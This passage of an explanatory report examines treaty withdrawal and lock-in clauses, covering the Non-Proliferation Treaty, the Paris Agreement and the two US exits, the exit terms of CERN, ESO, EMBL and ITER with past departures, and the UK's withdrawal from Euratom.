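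The three months would start when the government sent a notice with its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, not when a bill passed. Iran could make a stronger case than North Korea did in 1993, because bombing a member's nuclear facilities is unusual and plainly connected with the treaty's subject. Its opponents could answer that the treaty never guaranteed protection from attack and that Iran was in breach of its own obligations, but under Article X neither objection would stop the withdrawal.

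The notice period would also give less warning than its drafters intended. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to the level used in weapons. Without access, inspectors cannot confirm where that material is or how quickly Iran could enrich it further. The other parties therefore cannot tell whether Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within the three-month notice period.

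## Lock-in periods and the Paris Agreement

A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may give notice at any time, but it has to claim that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the main treaty on limiting climate change, a party needs no reason to leave, but it has to wait three years before it can give notice.

The goal of the agreement is to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Each party must submit a plan for its emissions every five years, but decides for itself how much to promise. The agreement builds on a 1992 treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which created the annual climate conferences. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement.

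### Article 28

Under the first of the exit clause's three paragraphs, a party may give notice of withdrawal "at any time after three years" from the date the agreement entered into force for that party. Under the second, the withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the party chooses. Under the third, a party that leaves the UNFCCC automatically leaves the Paris Agreement.

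The three-year lock-in period runs separately for each party. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, so states that had joined by then could leave on 4 November 2020 at the earliest, after the lock-in and a one-year notice period (UNFCCC secretariat, *On the Possibility to Withdraw from the Paris Agreement*, 2017).

Under the third paragraph of Article 28, a state that withdraws from the UNFCCC also withdraws from the Paris Agreement, which lets some states avoid the lock-in. The UNFCCC has its own three-year lock-in, but for its early members that ended in the 1990s. Any of them could therefore give notice under the convention the day after joining the Paris Agreement and leave both a year later. This has a serious drawback, because the state would give up its place in the whole system of climate negotiations to escape one part of it.

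### Two American exits

The United States accepted the agreement in September 2016 and became a party when it entered into force that November, four days before the presidential election that Donald Trump won. On 1 June 2017, Trump announced that the country would leave. The lock-in period had more than two years left, so the government waited to give notice until 4 November 2019, the first day allowed.

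The US withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden won that election and signed a new acceptance on his first day in office. The United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025), the order said the United States would consider its withdrawal "effective immediately" once it gave notice. The depositary applied Article 28 instead. Its notification, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), dates the notice to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026.

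| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in force for the United States | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| End of the lock-in | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| Decision announced | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Delay due to the lock-in | about 29 months | none |

Without a lock-in, Trump could have given notice in June 2017 and left in June 2018. By 2025, the second lock-in had been over for eleven months, and only the notice period remained. (The table assumes that the three years start again when a state rejoins. The UN's notification supports this by referring to the 2021 acceptance, but nothing turned on it, since three years from 2016 had passed as well.)

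The different results follow from when each president joined the agreement. The three-year lock-in is shorter than a four-year presidential term. Barack Obama joined in the last months of his presidency, so the lock-in covered most of Trump's first term. Biden rejoined almost immediately after taking office, so the lock-in ended before his term did. If the lock-in had been five years, the United States could not have given notice until February 2026 or left until February 2027.

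Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, a study of exit clauses, conclude that the clause in the Paris Agreement "essentially muted" the impact of the first U.S. withdrawal. This holds for membership, since the United States would have been outside the agreement for almost 1,000 days instead of 107 if it had left in June 2018 and returned when it did. The absence was also short because the first Trump administration did not bypass the lock-in by leaving the UNFCCC. It remained a party and, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, took a constructive part in UNFCCC meetings.

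### Leaving the parent convention

The second Trump administration is also leaving the UNFCCC. On 7 January 2026 the president signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 bodies and agreements, including the UNFCCC (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). But for United Nations bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding, which a government can do without leaving a treaty.

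The formal notice followed on 27 February 2026. According to the United Nations' depositary notification, *United States of America* (2026), the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027. No other country has left the convention, as Lawfare points out.

The United States was therefore still a party to the UNFCCC when the annual conference opened in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, but it sent no official delegation. Some members of Congress went on their own initiative, without power to negotiate for the country (Al-Monitor, *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey*, 2026). *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reported that some negotiators were already thinking about an American return if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028.

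Rejoining the Paris Agreement would take the United States longer than it did in 2021, when Biden's signature was enough and the wait was 30 days. Once its exit from the convention takes effect, the country will have to rejoin the convention first, which takes 90 days after it deposits its papers, and then the agreement, which takes another 30 days. A president who started the process on 20 January 2029 could bring the country back into the convention on 20 April and into the agreement on 20 May.

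Both lock-ins would then start again, so the United States could not get around Article 28 for the first three years. But the lock-ins would end in April and May 2032. A president who took office in January 2033 could give notice under both treaties on the first day, as Trump could under the Paris Agreement in 2025.

A delay of 120 days matters less than a dispute in American law over whether a president could rejoin the UNFCCC without a new Senate vote. Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement without the Senate's consent because the United States treats it as an executive agreement. The UNFCCC did go to the Senate, which approved it without opposition in 1992. The legal scholars Sue Biniaz and Jean Galbraith argue in Just Security that this consent remains valid unless the Senate repeals it, so a future president could rely on it to rejoin. Other experts told Scientific American that the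 consent ends when the country withdraws. If they are right, a president would need a new two-thirds vote, which would be much harder to win today than in 1992.

The courts may never decide whether a president can leave or rejoin a treaty without the Senate. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate Whether* quotes Gerrard, a legal expert, who suggests that judges who treat leaving as a political question might treat rejoining as one too. In practice that would favour whoever was president.

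Republican senators have tried to settle the matter through legislation. In January 2026, John Barrasso and 23 colleagues introduced the No Climate Treaties Act, which would require a two-thirds Senate vote to join or rejoin any international climate agreement, including Paris (The Washington Times, 2026). The bill has little chance of passing soon because Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections.

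### Tying exit to the promise

During the Paris Agreement negotiations, AILAC, a group of Latin American countries that included Chile, Colombia and Peru, proposed keeping the three-year lock-in but replacing the one-year notice period. A withdrawal would take effect only when the party's "then current mitigation commitment" (its promise to limit emissions) had expired, and only if the party had met every obligation connected with that commitment.

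According to Harvard Law School, the Biden administration had committed the United States to cutting emissions by 50 to 52 per cent by 2030. Under AILAC's wording, the second American withdrawal, notified in January 2025, could not have taken effect before the end of 2030, and the country would also have had to meet that target. Article 28 allowed it to leave almost five years earlier, with no obligation to meet the target.

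If a state can promise to cut emissions by 2030 but leave in 2026, its promise is worth less to other states, which may have set their own targets partly in response. AILAC's proposal would have addressed this weakness by making membership last as long as the promise.

AILAC's wording would have had its own problems, though. A party that wanted to be able to leave easily could have promised less, or for a shorter time, since the agreement leaves both largely to the party. The wording also removed the one-year minimum, so a state that gave notice a month before its commitment expired could have left a month later. A state that missed its target, however, might never have been free to leave. The League of Nations had a similar condition but did not apply it to Japan or Germany. It is also unclear what "discharged" would have meant under the final agreement, which requires a party to submit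 a plan and take measures towards it but imposes no legal duty to hit the target.

The final text kept the one-year notice period. Negotiators of other treaties have used almost identical wording for a three-year lock-in followed by one year's notice, including in the UNFCCC in 1992 and Article 30 of the draft treaty on plastic pollution in August 2025. The lawyers who checked the plastics draft called the article "legally sound as is" and recommended no changes (UNEP, *Output text of the Legal Drafting Group*, 2025). This looks like the habit that Peacock and colleagues suspected was behind notice periods, since there is no obvious reason for plastic waste to need the same three years as greenhouse gases.

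### Longer commitments

Other treaties have locked their parties in for longer, and they differ in what happens to a party that does not withdraw at the first opportunity.

| Treaty | Earliest exit | If a party waits longer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | four years after the party's own start | it can leave on one year's notice |
| European Convention on Human Rights | five and a half years after joining | it can leave on six months' notice |
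| ILO model clause | eleven years after the convention's start | once the window closes, it must wait for the next, ten years later |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 31 December 1936 | the treaty ends two years after notice |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Under Article XXIII, the treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless one of the five gave two years' notice. Strictly speaking, this was a minimum term and not a lock-in period, because a party could give notice before the end of 1936, although the notice would not take effect until then.

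Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the first opportunity. Ambassador Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the system of ratios. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, the American Secretary of State, Hull (1934), expressed "genuine regret" but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He also stressed that the limits still applied and that the governments had two years to consider what should follow (reproduced in the online archive ibiblio).

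One party's notice ended the Washington treaty for everyone. The other four parties were therefore not left bound while a rival built weapons, as the remaining parties to an ordinary arms treaty are. The rule also meant that Japan alone could end the whole system, including the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which Time described as a supplement to the earlier treaty and which expired on the same day.

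The notice period led to talks but no settlement. The treaty required the five powers to confer within a year of a notice, and they met in London in December 1935. Japan walked out the following month.

A known end date also lets the parties spend an agreement's last years preparing for it to lapse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, raises this as an objection to fixed terms in general. Japanese designers were drawing up plans for the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in 1935, while the naval treaty's limits were still in force. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. None of this preparation broke the treaty, because it limited ships but not design work.

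The windows in ILO conventions work differently, because a party that misses one is bound for another ten years. In July 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that members of the European Community could not ban night work for women if they allowed it for men. France had such a ban, and an ILO convention of 1948 obliged it to keep one. The convention's exit window was due to close on 27 February 1992. France and several other Community members gave notice that month. If France had missed the window, its obligations would have conflicted until 2002 at the earliest.

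A government that is unsure about staying in a treaty may leave because the withdrawal window is about to close. Under the Paris Agreement, it can take another year to decide and still be free to withdraw. Under an ILO convention, waiting another year may bind it for ten more, so it may give notice as a precaution. Withdrawal windows make membership more predictable while they are closed, but they concentrate the pressure to leave in one year out of ten.

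The European Convention on Human Rights, which now has 46 member states, allows a state to withdraw only after five years' membership and with six months' notice. A government that has just replaced a dictatorship could use such a rule to bind its successors through the fragile early years. But the five-year rule has not delayed any departures. Only Greece, in 1970, and Russia, in 2022, have left, after 16 and 24 years as parties. A lock-in that starts when a state joins does not stop a long-standing member from changing its mind. Russia ceased to be a party because it was no longer a member of the Council of Europe, the convention's parent organisation, a link similar to the one between the Paris Agreement and the UNFCCC.

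### Why the length varies

Huikuri and Shim asked why only some governments accept long lock-ins. They coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly. Some of these treaties allow termination at any time, while others bar it for an initial period of between five years and several decades. After that period, the strictest allow it only in recurring windows, like the ILO's. For each treaty, they calculated how long it would stay in force if a party tried to end it on the day after ratifying. By the same measure, the Paris Agreement binds a party for four years.

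Huikuri and Shim argue that a country whose firms invest abroad faces a dilemma. It wants to bind the government that receives the money, which might later seize a factory, but the lock-in also limits the investing country's freedom to change its own policies. Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power, for example, led to a costly dispute with investors. Huikuri and Shim expected democracies to accept this limit mainly when they distrusted the other government, and found that treaties did have longer commitment periods when the receiving state was less democratic. They found no such pattern when the investing state was an autocracy.

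Two countries can tailor a lock-in period to their circumstances, but the Paris Agreement has one rule for nearly 200 parties, whether their policies are stable or reverse at every election. A longer lock-in would have constrained the United States more, but negotiators would have had to ask every party to accept it. Lock-ins are easier to agree on when members jointly fund a project that the rest could not finish if one left, as in research organisations such as CERN. A treaty can also bind a state after it has left. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a withdrawal.

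Huikuri and Shim think that strict clauses mainly determine when a state leaves once it has decided to go, and they do not claim that the clauses prevent exit. The two American departures also suggest that the clauses mainly affect timing.

### Membership without compliance

When Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, he also said that the United States would immediately stop carrying out its emissions plan and paying into the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. The country remained a party for more than three years, but the lock-in could not make it carry out the plan. The agreement has no penalties, and its compliance committee can only offer advice and assistance.

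The United States behaved quite differently the second time it was a reluctant member. The first Trump administration kept sending negotiators. In 2025, when the country was still a party to both the Paris Agreement and the UNFCCC, the second administration skipped important meetings and did not submit a required report on greenhouse gas emissions. Biniaz and Galbraith describe it as already acting like a non-party, and expect formal withdrawal from the UNFCCC to make little practical difference at first. Since the country's legal position as a party was much the same in both periods, the change must have come from the government's choices.

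Keeping an unwilling state in the agreement can also do harm. The climate conferences take most decisions by consensus, so a member that opposes their purpose can delay the others. Biniaz and Galbraith suspect that many parties were relieved when the administration did not take part.

The lock-in could have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement until a newly elected government took office, but it was eleven weeks too short. The first US withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and Biden took office on 20 January 2021. If the lock-in had been three months longer, Biden could have revoked the notice and prevented that withdrawal.

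## Leaving CERN, ESO, EMBL and ITER

Members of a shared laboratory must pay for it every year, a more concrete duty than the parties to the Paris Agreement have. If one stops paying, the others have to make up the money or do less research.

Four research organisations have withdrawal articles that deal with this problem. CERN, near Geneva, studies particle physics with large accelerators. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) runs telescopes in Chile, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) is based in Heidelberg. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its founding members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom).

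### Four withdrawal articles

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, did not let members give notice until it had been in force for seven years. EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012) has a six-year lock-in that also runs from its entry into force. Both periods ended decades ago, so they do not bind new members. ESO's 1962 convention, reprinted in its *Basic Texts* (2012), has a ten-year lock-in that starts when each member joins. The ITER terms are in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006).

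| | CERN | ESO | EMBL | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in period | seven years from the convention's start (29 September 1954) | ten years from the member's own entry | six years from the agreement's start | ten years from the agreement's start |
| Notice period | to the end of the next financial year | the same | the same | the same |
| Who may not leave | no one | no one | no one | Euratom, the host |
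| What a leaver still pays | dues until exit; no rule on later costs | dues until exit; no rule on later costs | dues until exit; no rule on later costs | its full construction contribution, and a share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation |
| Share of assets | none; only members at the time of dissolution share a surplus | none, and no refund of contributions | none; same rule as CERN | no provision; France receives the facilities at the end |
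| Intellectual property | CERN must make its results public | no provision | EMBL must make its results public | existing licences survive the exit |

The notice period is at least a year, but its length depends on when the member gives notice. The financial year at CERN, ESO and EMBL is the calendar year, so a member that gives notice on 31 December 2030 leaves on 31 December 2031, while one that gives notice a day later stays and keeps paying until 31 December 2032. The remaining members always have at least one full budget year to adjust.

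CERN and EMBL can also create new lock-ins for particular programmes. When CERN's council approves a programme, it may set, by a two-thirds majority, a minimum period of participation and a limit on spending during that period. EMBL's council must set both, by unanimous vote. Few governments would accept a long commitment without a spending limit. If the period is eight years and the limit is 500 million euros, a member that pays 10 per cent cannot leave for eight years, but the programme will cost it no more than 50 million euros.

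### Why shared machines need such terms

A large accelerator or telescope takes years to build and produces its results afterwards. If a member withdraws during construction, the others can be left with an unfinished machine and contracts they can't afford.

A member has the most reason to leave early in construction, when most of its contributions are still unpaid. Suppose a machine takes ten years to build, costs one member 10 million a year, and should bring that member benefits worth 120 million. After three years, a new government decides that the benefits will be worth only 60 million. It still has 70 million to pay, so it gains by leaving. Had it decided this after six years, with 40 million left to pay, it would have stayed. A lock-in over the first years of construction therefore protects the project when the risk of withdrawal is highest.

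Physicists in a former member state can still read CERN's published results, which makes leaving less damaging. But they lose easy access to the machine and a say in what it does.

Governments might also be tempted to wait until others have paid for a machine and then join. CERN, ESO and EMBL all require late joiners to make a special contribution towards capital costs that the members have already paid. This contribution normally reduces what the other members pay.

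### Dividing a leaver's share

Consider a hypothetical laboratory that has four members and spends 1,000 million euros a year. Member A, which pays 10 per cent, gives notice in March 2030. It leaves on 31 December 2031 and pays its 100 million in both years. EMBL's agreement requires a new scale of contributions from the start of the financial year after an exit, so under its rule the others would pay more from 1 January 2032:

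*New share = old share ÷ (1 − the leaver's share)*

| Member | Old share | Old payment (millions) | New share | New payment (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | none | none |
| B | 40% | 400 | 44.4% | 444 |
| C | 30% | 300 | 33.3% | 333 |
| D | 20% | 200 | 22.2% | 222 |

Each remaining member pays 11 per cent more for the same research. They could instead cut the budget from 1 billion to 900 million, but a laboratory cannot easily save on electricity, maintenance or existing contracts. If 700 million of the spending is fixed, the 100 million cut must come from the other 300 million, reducing it by a third.

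The higher bills may also lead another member to leave. If C leaves next, B has to pay 667 million and D 333 million, two-thirds more than D paid at the start.

One member's exit has less effect in a larger organisation. Aguilar-Benitez (2023), in *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain*, puts the contributions of CERN's member states in 2023 at 1,175 million Swiss francs, of which Spain paid 85 million. If Spain had left and the other members had covered its share in full, their bills would have risen by about 8 per cent. Germany pays roughly a fifth of the total, so its departure would have raised the other members' bills by about a quarter.

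A cap on contributions affects who covers the shortfall when a member leaves. No ESO member has to pay more than a third of the annual contributions to the initial programme, and France and West Germany were both at that limit when ESO began. If Belgium, which paid 11 per cent, had left the original five members, only the Netherlands and Sweden could have made up the difference, and their payments would have risen by about half.

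A laboratory also has long-term liabilities, which can far exceed a year's dues. The CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal* puts CERN's at about 7 billion francs for pensions and 3 billion for health insurance, together more than eight years of member contributions at the 2023 level. The convention has no rule on how much of this a departing state must cover. CERN's management submitted a paper on the question to the council in 2012.

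### ITER's terms in detail

Euratom is the "host party" and France the "host state". Euratom pays about 45 per cent of the construction costs, and each of the other six members pays about 9 per cent. The host must also provide the land, roads, cooling water, power connections and an international school for the children of staff. It gains much of the local employment in return.

Article 26 of the ITER Agreement allows any party except Euratom, the host, to withdraw. The project could continue if another member left, but the reactor can't be moved. Euratom can be released only if all the parties agree, for example by ending the agreement. CERN's convention and EMBL's agreement make no exception for hosts, so Switzerland and Germany could leave the laboratories they host. Britain took part in ITER only through Euratom and lost that route when it left Euratom.

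The ITER agreement entered into force in October 2007 and barred withdrawal for ten years, so the six members other than Euratom, the host, have been free to give notice since October 2017. Before it entered into force, they applied it provisionally and could have left on 120 days' notice. When they signed, the members expected the first experiments in 2016, so the lock-in would have covered construction. Under a schedule presented in 2024, research begins in 2034, seventeen years after the lock-in ended.

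Withdrawal does not affect a party's contribution to construction costs, and this rule protects the project during the delay. A member that had promised components and cash worth 1,000 million euros and delivered 700 million before leaving would still owe the other 300 million. In the earlier example of the ten-year machine, the government that lost interest after three years would have saved nothing on construction by leaving. Unlike a lock-in, the debt doesn't expire when the work runs late. AILAC proposed a similar rule for the Paris Agreement, which would have tied a party's exit to its emissions promise.

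Collecting the debt could still be difficult. ITER members deliver much of their contribution as parts made by their own industries, and if a former member stopped work on a magnet, another manufacturer might need years to make it. The ITER agreement also gives no court compulsory jurisdiction over disputes. The parties must consult and may ask for mediation, but arbitration requires both sides' consent. CERN and EMBL, where departing members owe much less, send unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice unless the states involved choose another method.

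A party that leaves while the reactor is operating must also pay its agreed share of the cost of decommissioning (dismantling the plant and dealing with its radioactive parts). The members build up a fund for this during operation, and ITER eventually hands it to France along with the facilities. If decommissioning costs 1,000 million euros, a member with a 10 per cent share must contribute 100 million. If it has paid 40 million into the fund when it leaves, it presumably owes another 60 million.

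The article does not mention decommissioning costs for a party that leaves during construction. A member could therefore avoid its share of these costs by leaving just before the reactor starts, although it would have helped pay for the whole machine and would take no part in the experiments.

ITER members must license inventions from the project to one another, free of charge and irrevocably, for publicly funded fusion research. These licences survive withdrawal, so a former member and the remaining members can keep using each other's inventions. The former member has no right to inventions the project produces after it leaves.

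A dissatisfied ITER member may have more influence by staying than by leaving. The ITER agreement lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and sets aside the last five for shutting the reactor down. But the 2024 schedule does not start experiments with the main fusion fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, until 2039. The members therefore need to extend the agreement, and they can add at most ten years. They must decide unanimously by October 2036, so any one of them could block the extension.

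### Yugoslavia and Spain leave CERN

Yugoslavia, one of CERN's twelve founders, left at the end of 1961 because it had trouble paying its contributions. According to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*, it warned the other members informally in May of that year and gave formal notice on 29 September, seven years to the day after the convention entered into force. The lock-in period seems to have determined when it left. Under the convention's present wording, the same notice would have taken effect at the end of 1962. Two of Yugoslavia's successor states have since joined CERN, Serbia in 2019 and Slovenia as its 25th member.

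Spain joined CERN in 1961 and soon asked to pay less. The other members reduced its contributions by 50 per cent for 1964, 35 per cent for 1965 and 20 per cent for 1966. CERN's *Spain quits* records that the finance committee then rejected a request for a further 35 per cent reduction. Aguilar-Benitez adds that the council allowed a 20 per cent reduction for 1967 and kept the contribution at that level in 1968. In the summer of 1968, Spain asked for a 50 per cent reduction for five years and said it would otherwise leave at the end of the year.

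Spain sent CERN letters of withdrawal in August and October 1968 but asked the council to hold them in suspense while it looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it wrote that it had found none and that its withdrawal had taken effect on 31 December 1968. The council was asked only to take note. North Korea's suspended notice caused a lasting dispute, but at CERN little depended on the exact date, and the other members probably no longer expected Spain to pay another year's dues.

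Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reports that Spain could not afford its share of CERN's budget, which was rising to pay for a new accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron. Aguilar-Benitez mentions another grievance, that the site Spain had offered for the accelerator, at El Escorial near Madrid, had not made the shortlist. He suspects that this grievance was an excuse.

An amendment to CERN's convention might have helped Spain stay. It lets members opt out of some programmes if they take part in at least one basic programme, and it lists the new accelerator as a separate programme. The council recommended the amendment in December 1967, but it entered into force only in 1971, two years after Spain left.

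The departure hurt Spanish physics. Several researchers left the national nuclear energy board, and some doctoral students at CERN stayed abroad. The few who remained in Spain kept analysing CERN data with help from a group at the laboratory. Spain applied to return in 1982, when CERN's budget was no longer growing in real terms, and rejoined in 1983. Its contributions started at 30 per cent of the normal amount and rose over six years. CERN's *Member states* credits the return with a "renaissance" of particle physics in the country.

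Physicists had worked for Spain's return because they wanted full access, but the cost again seems to have determined when the government could agree to it. Spain remained a member when it fell behind on its payments in 1992–93 and again in 2011–12. CERN's director-general said in November 2012 that Spain owed 137 million francs. A CERN member normally loses its vote only when its arrears exceed two years' contributions, so a government in financial difficulty can pay late without leaving.

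### Austria's reversed decision

On 7 May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed leaving CERN to save money. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) puts the annual contribution at 16 million euros and quotes a ministry spokesman who said that CERN took 70 per cent of the country's funding for international cooperation in the natural sciences. Times Higher Education's *Physicists collide with Austria over Cern pullout* gives Austria's share of CERN's budget as about 2 per cent.

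Hahn hoped for looser cooperation and pointed out that some 30 countries already worked with CERN without being members. Austrian physicists feared they would become "second-class" at the laboratory, and their petition gathered more than 32,000 signatures, according to Banks (2009) in *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out*. The plan was also hard to defend because Austria had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, which was about to begin its experiments.

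Less than two weeks after the proposal, Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled Hahn. TFW's *Austrian Chancellor Overrules Science Minister* (2009) reports that Faymann did not want to damage Austria's reputation as a reliable partner. It also mentions tensions within the coalition and a cancer treatment centre that CERN scientists were helping Austria build.

Access and reputation mattered more than money in Austria's decision to stay in CERN. The withdrawal clause had at most a small effect, because Austria never gave notice, but it would have delayed the savings. According to taz's *Kein Austieg bei CERN* (2009), the payments would have stopped only in 2011, which fits notice in 2009 and an exit at the end of 2010.

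### The United States and the first ITER project

In 1992 the United States, Euratom, Japan and Russia agreed to spend six years designing a fusion reactor called ITER. The resulting design would have cost several billion dollars to build. When the agreement was due to expire in 1998, the other three parties continued the work, but Congress refused to pay for further American participation. The United States could leave without using a withdrawal clause because its commitment was about to expire.

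The remaining partners redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much, and President Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would join the negotiations on building it. The United States had left for financial reasons, so the lower cost made its return easier. American scientists also wanted access to an experiment that their country was not going to build alone.

The negotiators of the 2006 ITER agreement knew that one of the original partners had already left, which may be one reason they added a ten-year lock-in and a debt that remains after withdrawal. But these terms could not guarantee payment. In December 2007, two months after the agreement entered into force, Congress cut that year's American contribution from the requested 160 million dollars to about 11 million, although the United States was still bound by the lock-in.

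### Dubna after 2022

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research was founded in Dubna, Russia, in 1956 as the socialist countries' counterpart to CERN. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Czech Republic, Poland and Ukraine left the institute. Bulgaria and Slovakia reportedly suspended their participation.

These states had reasons other than saving money. In *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, Hryn'ova (2026) describes links between the institute and Dubna's arms industry, which makes cruise missiles that Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities. The institute's charter allows only peaceful uses of its results, but Hryn'ova argues that its training and joint projects have helped the missile makers. Her evidence, much of it from the institute's own research plans, is stronger for the existence of these ties than for how much they improved the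 missiles. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025.

The governments gave up access to the laboratory because of the war and because Russia hosts it, not because of the exit clause or the cost of membership. A rule like ITER's, which binds only the host to stay, would not have prevented these departures, since Russia did not want to leave.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN suspended the observer status of Russia and the Dubna institute in March 2022. At ITER, Russia is a full party. CERN and EMBL can expel, by a two-thirds vote, a member that fails to meet its obligations, but the ITER agreement has no procedure for expulsion. ITER's other partners also still needed the parts that Russia had promised. In November 2022, nine months into the war, a ring-shaped magnet for the reactor left St Petersburg by ship for France.

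## The United Kingdom's exit from Euratom

Leaving Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had wider effects on the United Kingdom than leaving a laboratory such as CERN would. The country lost its route into ITER, as well as the organisation that inspected its civil nuclear sites and held many of its nuclear trade agreements. It had to replace the inspections and agreements before Euratom's rules stopped applying.

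### What Euratom did for Britain

Euratom dates from 1957, and Britain joined both it and the European Economic Community in 1973. UK Parliament's *Brexit*, a House of Lords report on energy security, explains that Euratom is legally separate from the European Union but shares its institutions.

Euratom's inspectors checked that British operators could account for their civil uranium and plutonium, so that nobody could divert the material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, Britain did not have to accept IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had volunteered to do so in three-way agreements with the IAEA and Euratom.

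Many governments allow nuclear exports only to countries with which they have a nuclear cooperation agreement. Euratom had such agreements with the United States, Japan, Australia and Canada, among others, and ran a common market in nuclear goods, services and workers (Nuclear Engineering International, *Exiting Euratom*).

Euratom formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil industries. The companies that held the material had an unlimited right to use it, so the rule made little difference to them, but a departing country had to settle who would own the material afterwards. Euratom also funded nuclear research, and its largest fusion experiment, the Joint European Torus (JET), was at Culham in Oxfordshire.

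### One exit or two

The Euratom Treaty had no exit clause until 2009, when Article 106a applied Article 50 of the EU Treaty to it. Under Article 50, a state gives notice to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government. Its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement enters into force, or two years after notice if there is no agreement. The European Council can extend the two years, but only unanimously and with the departing state's consent.

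Lawyers disagreed about whether a state that left the EU also had to leave Euratom. EU Law Analysis (2017) set out two readings of Article 106a. Either a state could use Article 50 to leave one organisation and stay in the other, or leaving the EU meant leaving both. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery took the first view, on the grounds that Article 106a replaces "the Union" in Article 50 with Euratom for Euratom's purposes, so a notice to leave the EU would not have affected Britain's membership of Euratom. Herbert Smith Freehills, another firm, also concluded that Britain was not legally required to leave.

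The government relied on a 2008 British law under which references to the EU include Euratom. Leech and Cowen rejected this argument in *Viewpoint* and noted that neither side had mentioned Euratom in the 2016 referendum campaign. The law was also a weak basis because a definition in a British statute cannot determine what a European treaty requires.

A better argument for leaving was practical. Euratom shares its council and court with the EU, so if the United Kingdom had stayed only in Euratom, it would have needed ministers and judges in EU institutions after leaving the EU. The other members would have had to agree on how that could work.

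A statement widely quoted at the time, reproduced by Watt-Logic (2017), said the government's decision to leave Euratom was not based on "a fundamental critique of the way that it works". The Institute for Government instead pointed to two of Prime Minister Theresa May's "red lines". Staying would have kept Britain under the EU's Court of Justice on some nuclear matters and limited its control over the migration of nuclear specialists.

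Members of Parliament tried to separate the Euratom exit from the EU exit, but their amendment lost by 49 votes, according to Galsworthy. Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice of withdrawal from both organisations in one letter on 29 March 2017.

If the exits from the EU and Euratom were legally separate, Britain could have delayed its Euratom notice until the replacement arrangements were nearly ready. Lawyers writing in World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* had warned against treating the Euratom exit as automatic. They argued that this turned a problem shared by all the members into one that Britain had to solve by a deadline.

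### What had to be ready by exit day

The arrangements that replaced Euratom's depended on one another. Britain first needed a law empowering its own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), to run safeguards. The ONR then needed inspectors and a computer system to produce the reports that the IAEA requires. Britain also needed new agreements with the IAEA, because the old ones relied on Euratom's inspections. Foreign governments wanted to know that safeguards would continue before they committed to nuclear trade.

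Officials worked on all this at the same time. Britain signed its agreement with the United States in May 2018, seven weeks before the safeguards law received royal assent, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2018). The later dates come from the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019).

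| Step | Date | Months after notice (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement with the United States signed | 4 May 2018 | 13 |
| Nuclear Safeguards Act becomes law | 26 June 2018 | 15 |
| British Parliament ratifies the agreements with the IAEA, the United States, Australia and Canada | December 2018 | 21 |
| Detailed safeguards regulations made | 7 February 2019 | 22 |
| Exchange of notes with Japan | 22 February 2019 | 23 |
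| Canadian Parliament approves its agreement | 27 February 2019 | 23 |
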